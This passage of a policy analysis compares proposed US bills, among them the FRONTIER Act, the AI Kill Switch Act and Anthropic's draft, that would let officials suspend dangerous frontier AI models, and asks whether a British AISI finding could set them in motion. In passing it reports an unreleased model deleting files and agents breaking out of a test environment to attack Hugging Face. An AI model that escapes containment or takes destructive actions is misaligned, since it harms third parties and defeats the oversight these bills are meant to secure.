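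| Senate draft | The government; department not reported | Not reported | Company can sue in federal court | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal district judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat above the threshold; how much proof is not reported | The judge decides before any suspension | Yes | Overrides some rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

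The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. If a court used that meaning, a developer could lose the hearing even if its own tests supported the opposite conclusion.

An older bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes further than any of these. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text introduced in the Senate bars anyone who hasn't complied from deploying such a model, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

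### Whether a British finding could start the process

The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on AISI's evidence. Section 8(a)(1) would allow an order "upon finding that" a model's development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The section does not require the evidence to come from a US agency or a registered evaluator. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order "whether or not a technical assessment" exists. In the open-weights case, AISI's report could therefore be enough for the Secretary to stop publication for up to 45 days.

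A final order would require more work by the US government. If Commerce has published methods that are relevant to the danger, it must apply them to the model and attach the results. CAISSI could use the 45 days to repeat AISI's test, which would also answer the objection that an agency had let a foreign body make its decision.

The bill would require Commerce to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the hearing, with no exception for classified or foreign material. British officials would therefore have to accept that the developer will read any report of theirs that the Secretary relies on. Commerce could make little use of a report that Britain shared on condition that nobody pass it on.

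AISI's findings could also reach the Secretary through a private evaluator. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organization" that Commerce has licensed. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. It would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days if "new information" overturns its earlier conclusion that a risk was under control. An AISI finding could count as new information, though the evaluator would have to reach its own judgement.

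Finally, AISI could report critical safety incidents through the confidential channel, which the bill opens to any "member of the public". As in California, officials wouldn't have to review the public's reports. The Secretary would have no duty to issue an order, even after an evaluator's urgent referral.

The open-weights finding matches the bill's terms most closely. However, the definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model falls outside the definition because a free Chinese model gives the same help. Commerce would reply that Congress can't have meant help from other models to count as publicly available, because a separate exclusion for public information applies only to sources "other than a foundation model".

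The bill's definition expressly includes help with a "cyber weapon", which is relevant to the deployed-model finding. But AISI would still need to show that one attack could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Working code for breaking into an ordinary company's network might not meet that test.

The unreleased model deleted some files, which is far from catastrophic. But the FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas California counts it only if it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. AISI's finding could give the developer that knowledge, so Commerce would probably learn about the model even if it couldn't suspend it.

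The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude nearly all of AISI's work as grounds for a shutdown. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", and the bill defines such an incident as one "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A test finding could still lead officials to look for a real incident, and the bill would let them subpoena the company's records.

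Lieu's account of the bill is broader than its text. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a power to prevent harm. The bill's exclusion for testing might cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu cites as a reason to pass the bill, because the attack began during OpenAI's evaluation. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke out of their closed environment. OpenAI could answer that it was still running a structured test, though a badly contained one. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill.

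Homeland Security couldn't easily settle it by regulation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the text only lets the department update the definitions of the companies and the technology. The department must also consider requiring developers to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model down, for when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. AISI's findings would be good evidence of such a risk. If the department wrote the requirement well, a British warning could lead to those measures before any harm occurred, though it still wouldn't support an emergency order.

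Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review every covered model, even without a test finding. The NSA could presumably use a British report when deciding what to recommend. Gottheimer says private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That objection applies much less to AISI, because the British government already exchanges intelligence with the NSA. But if AISI found a bypass after release, as in the deployed-model case, the developer apparently wouldn't need a new review unless it substantially modified the model.

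Anthropic's draft relies on evaluators from a Commerce Department registry, who must report an imminent threat within 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* suggests that the department would then have to take the evidence to a judge, while The News International says only that it could. Neither account describes a way for a foreign tester to start this process. AISI's safest course would be to convince a registered evaluator of the threat. Commerce might also be able to go to court with British evidence alone, unless the draft requires an evaluator's report. Accounts of the Senate draft don't cover the source of evidence.

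Another Moran bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, could make developers disclose a British finding. They would have seven days to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify Congress. If "dangerous capabilities" includes those that outsiders discover, the deployed-model and open-weights findings would both qualify.

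### The case for a statutory power

Officials have already stopped a model without a law written for the purpose. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Lieu announced the AI Kill Switch Act and said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June export order shows why, because Lutnick's letter set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, any fix that would be enough, and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the company met those criteria.

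A statute could also fit the danger better than export control does. It would protect American users as well as foreigners, and it would cover a model that only a company's own staff use. Officials could restrict one feature or one group of customers instead of the whole model.

The FRONTIER Act would also help AISI because it does not count access given mainly for evaluation as "deployment". An order suspending deployment would therefore still let AISI check whether the developer's fix worked, while a repeat of the June order might not.

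Supporters can also point out that a developer could challenge a final order in court under the ordinary test of whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. That test is much easier for a developer to meet than the *ultra vires* standard for export orders.

However, no court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the FRONTIER Act could end before any judge reviewed it, and perhaps before the department had reached a decision in the hearing. This delay would be especially hard to defend in the open-weights case, where the company could argue that a 45-day ban on publishing, with no prompt court decision, is the kind of censorship that *Freedman v. Maryland* forbids. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by having a judge decide first. A sensible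 compromise would let Commerce suspend a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval after that.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that an administration would use the power against companies it dislikes, and the FRONTIER Act gives some support to that concern. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company might therefore face little resistance inside the department.

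The sponsors' best reply is that the present situation is worse. Under their bill, Congress would receive every order within three days, and the department would have to publish final orders. A punitive order would therefore leave evidence, which the June letter did not. This reply is only partly persuasive, because a model could stay offline even after the order was disclosed.

Section 8 is also meant to replace improvised restrictions, by being the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the military-intelligence concern that Lutnick cited in June. Anthropic's draft would reportedly prevent this by barring every other department and officer from suspending a model. But the government would then have no power to act on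 a danger below the threshold, such as a bypass that could help criminals shut down several hospitals without killing 50 people.

Open models raise a harder problem. A company that sells access through an API can fix a bypass and ask Commerce to lift the order, but one that wants to publish weights may have no lasting fix to offer, because users can remove the safeguards. Commerce could keep renewing a 90-day order until it amounted to a permanent ban, while researchers and small firms turned to Chinese models. Supporters can reply that the power covers only the gravest risks and that nobody can recall published weights. That is a good answer for a model that really helps people make biological weapons, provided officials compare the model with what is already free to download.

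The objection about slower releases applies mainly to the American AI Security Act. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart, so a 60-day review could take up most of the time between two models. Delay also keeps useful security tools from defenders. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer replied that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". A better reply is that companies already test for weeks before a launch and the NSA could work at the same time. The emergency bills avoid most of this delay because they hold up only the models that officials restrict.

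### The drafters' interests

Anthropic would have to obey the law it is proposing, and it lost access to two products in June under a power it considers unfair. The draft sets a high threshold for government action, requires a judge to decide, and bars other departments from acting, all of which would protect Anthropic from a repeat. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, and investors would value that protection. These interests don't make the draft wrong, and requiring a judge would protect Anthropic's competitors too. But Congress should be wary of letting a developer choose how many people must be at risk before the government can act.

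Politicians also have institutional interests. Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained in June that the executive order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He was then the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and his bill would give the NSA the central role.

### After the November elections

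Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to a count by Lau and colleagues. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still before House committees. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new ones.

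State law has been the main source of conflict from the start. The sponsors' June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill would block state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill targets. Trahan's rewrite should win over some Democrats but may lose Republican votes.

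Lieu told CNBC that he wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but little time remains. Moran, his Republican partner on the bill, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, which should help if they reintroduce the bill. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill on 10 November, a week after the election, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. That left little chance of a vote before January.

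By late October, the senators had left for the pre-election break and made no progress on their proposal. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's schedule when the Democrats take over. Anthropic's text is still a lobbying draft.

The new majorities make a vote on some version of these bills more likely, but they don't guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed a mandatory system, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including those of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
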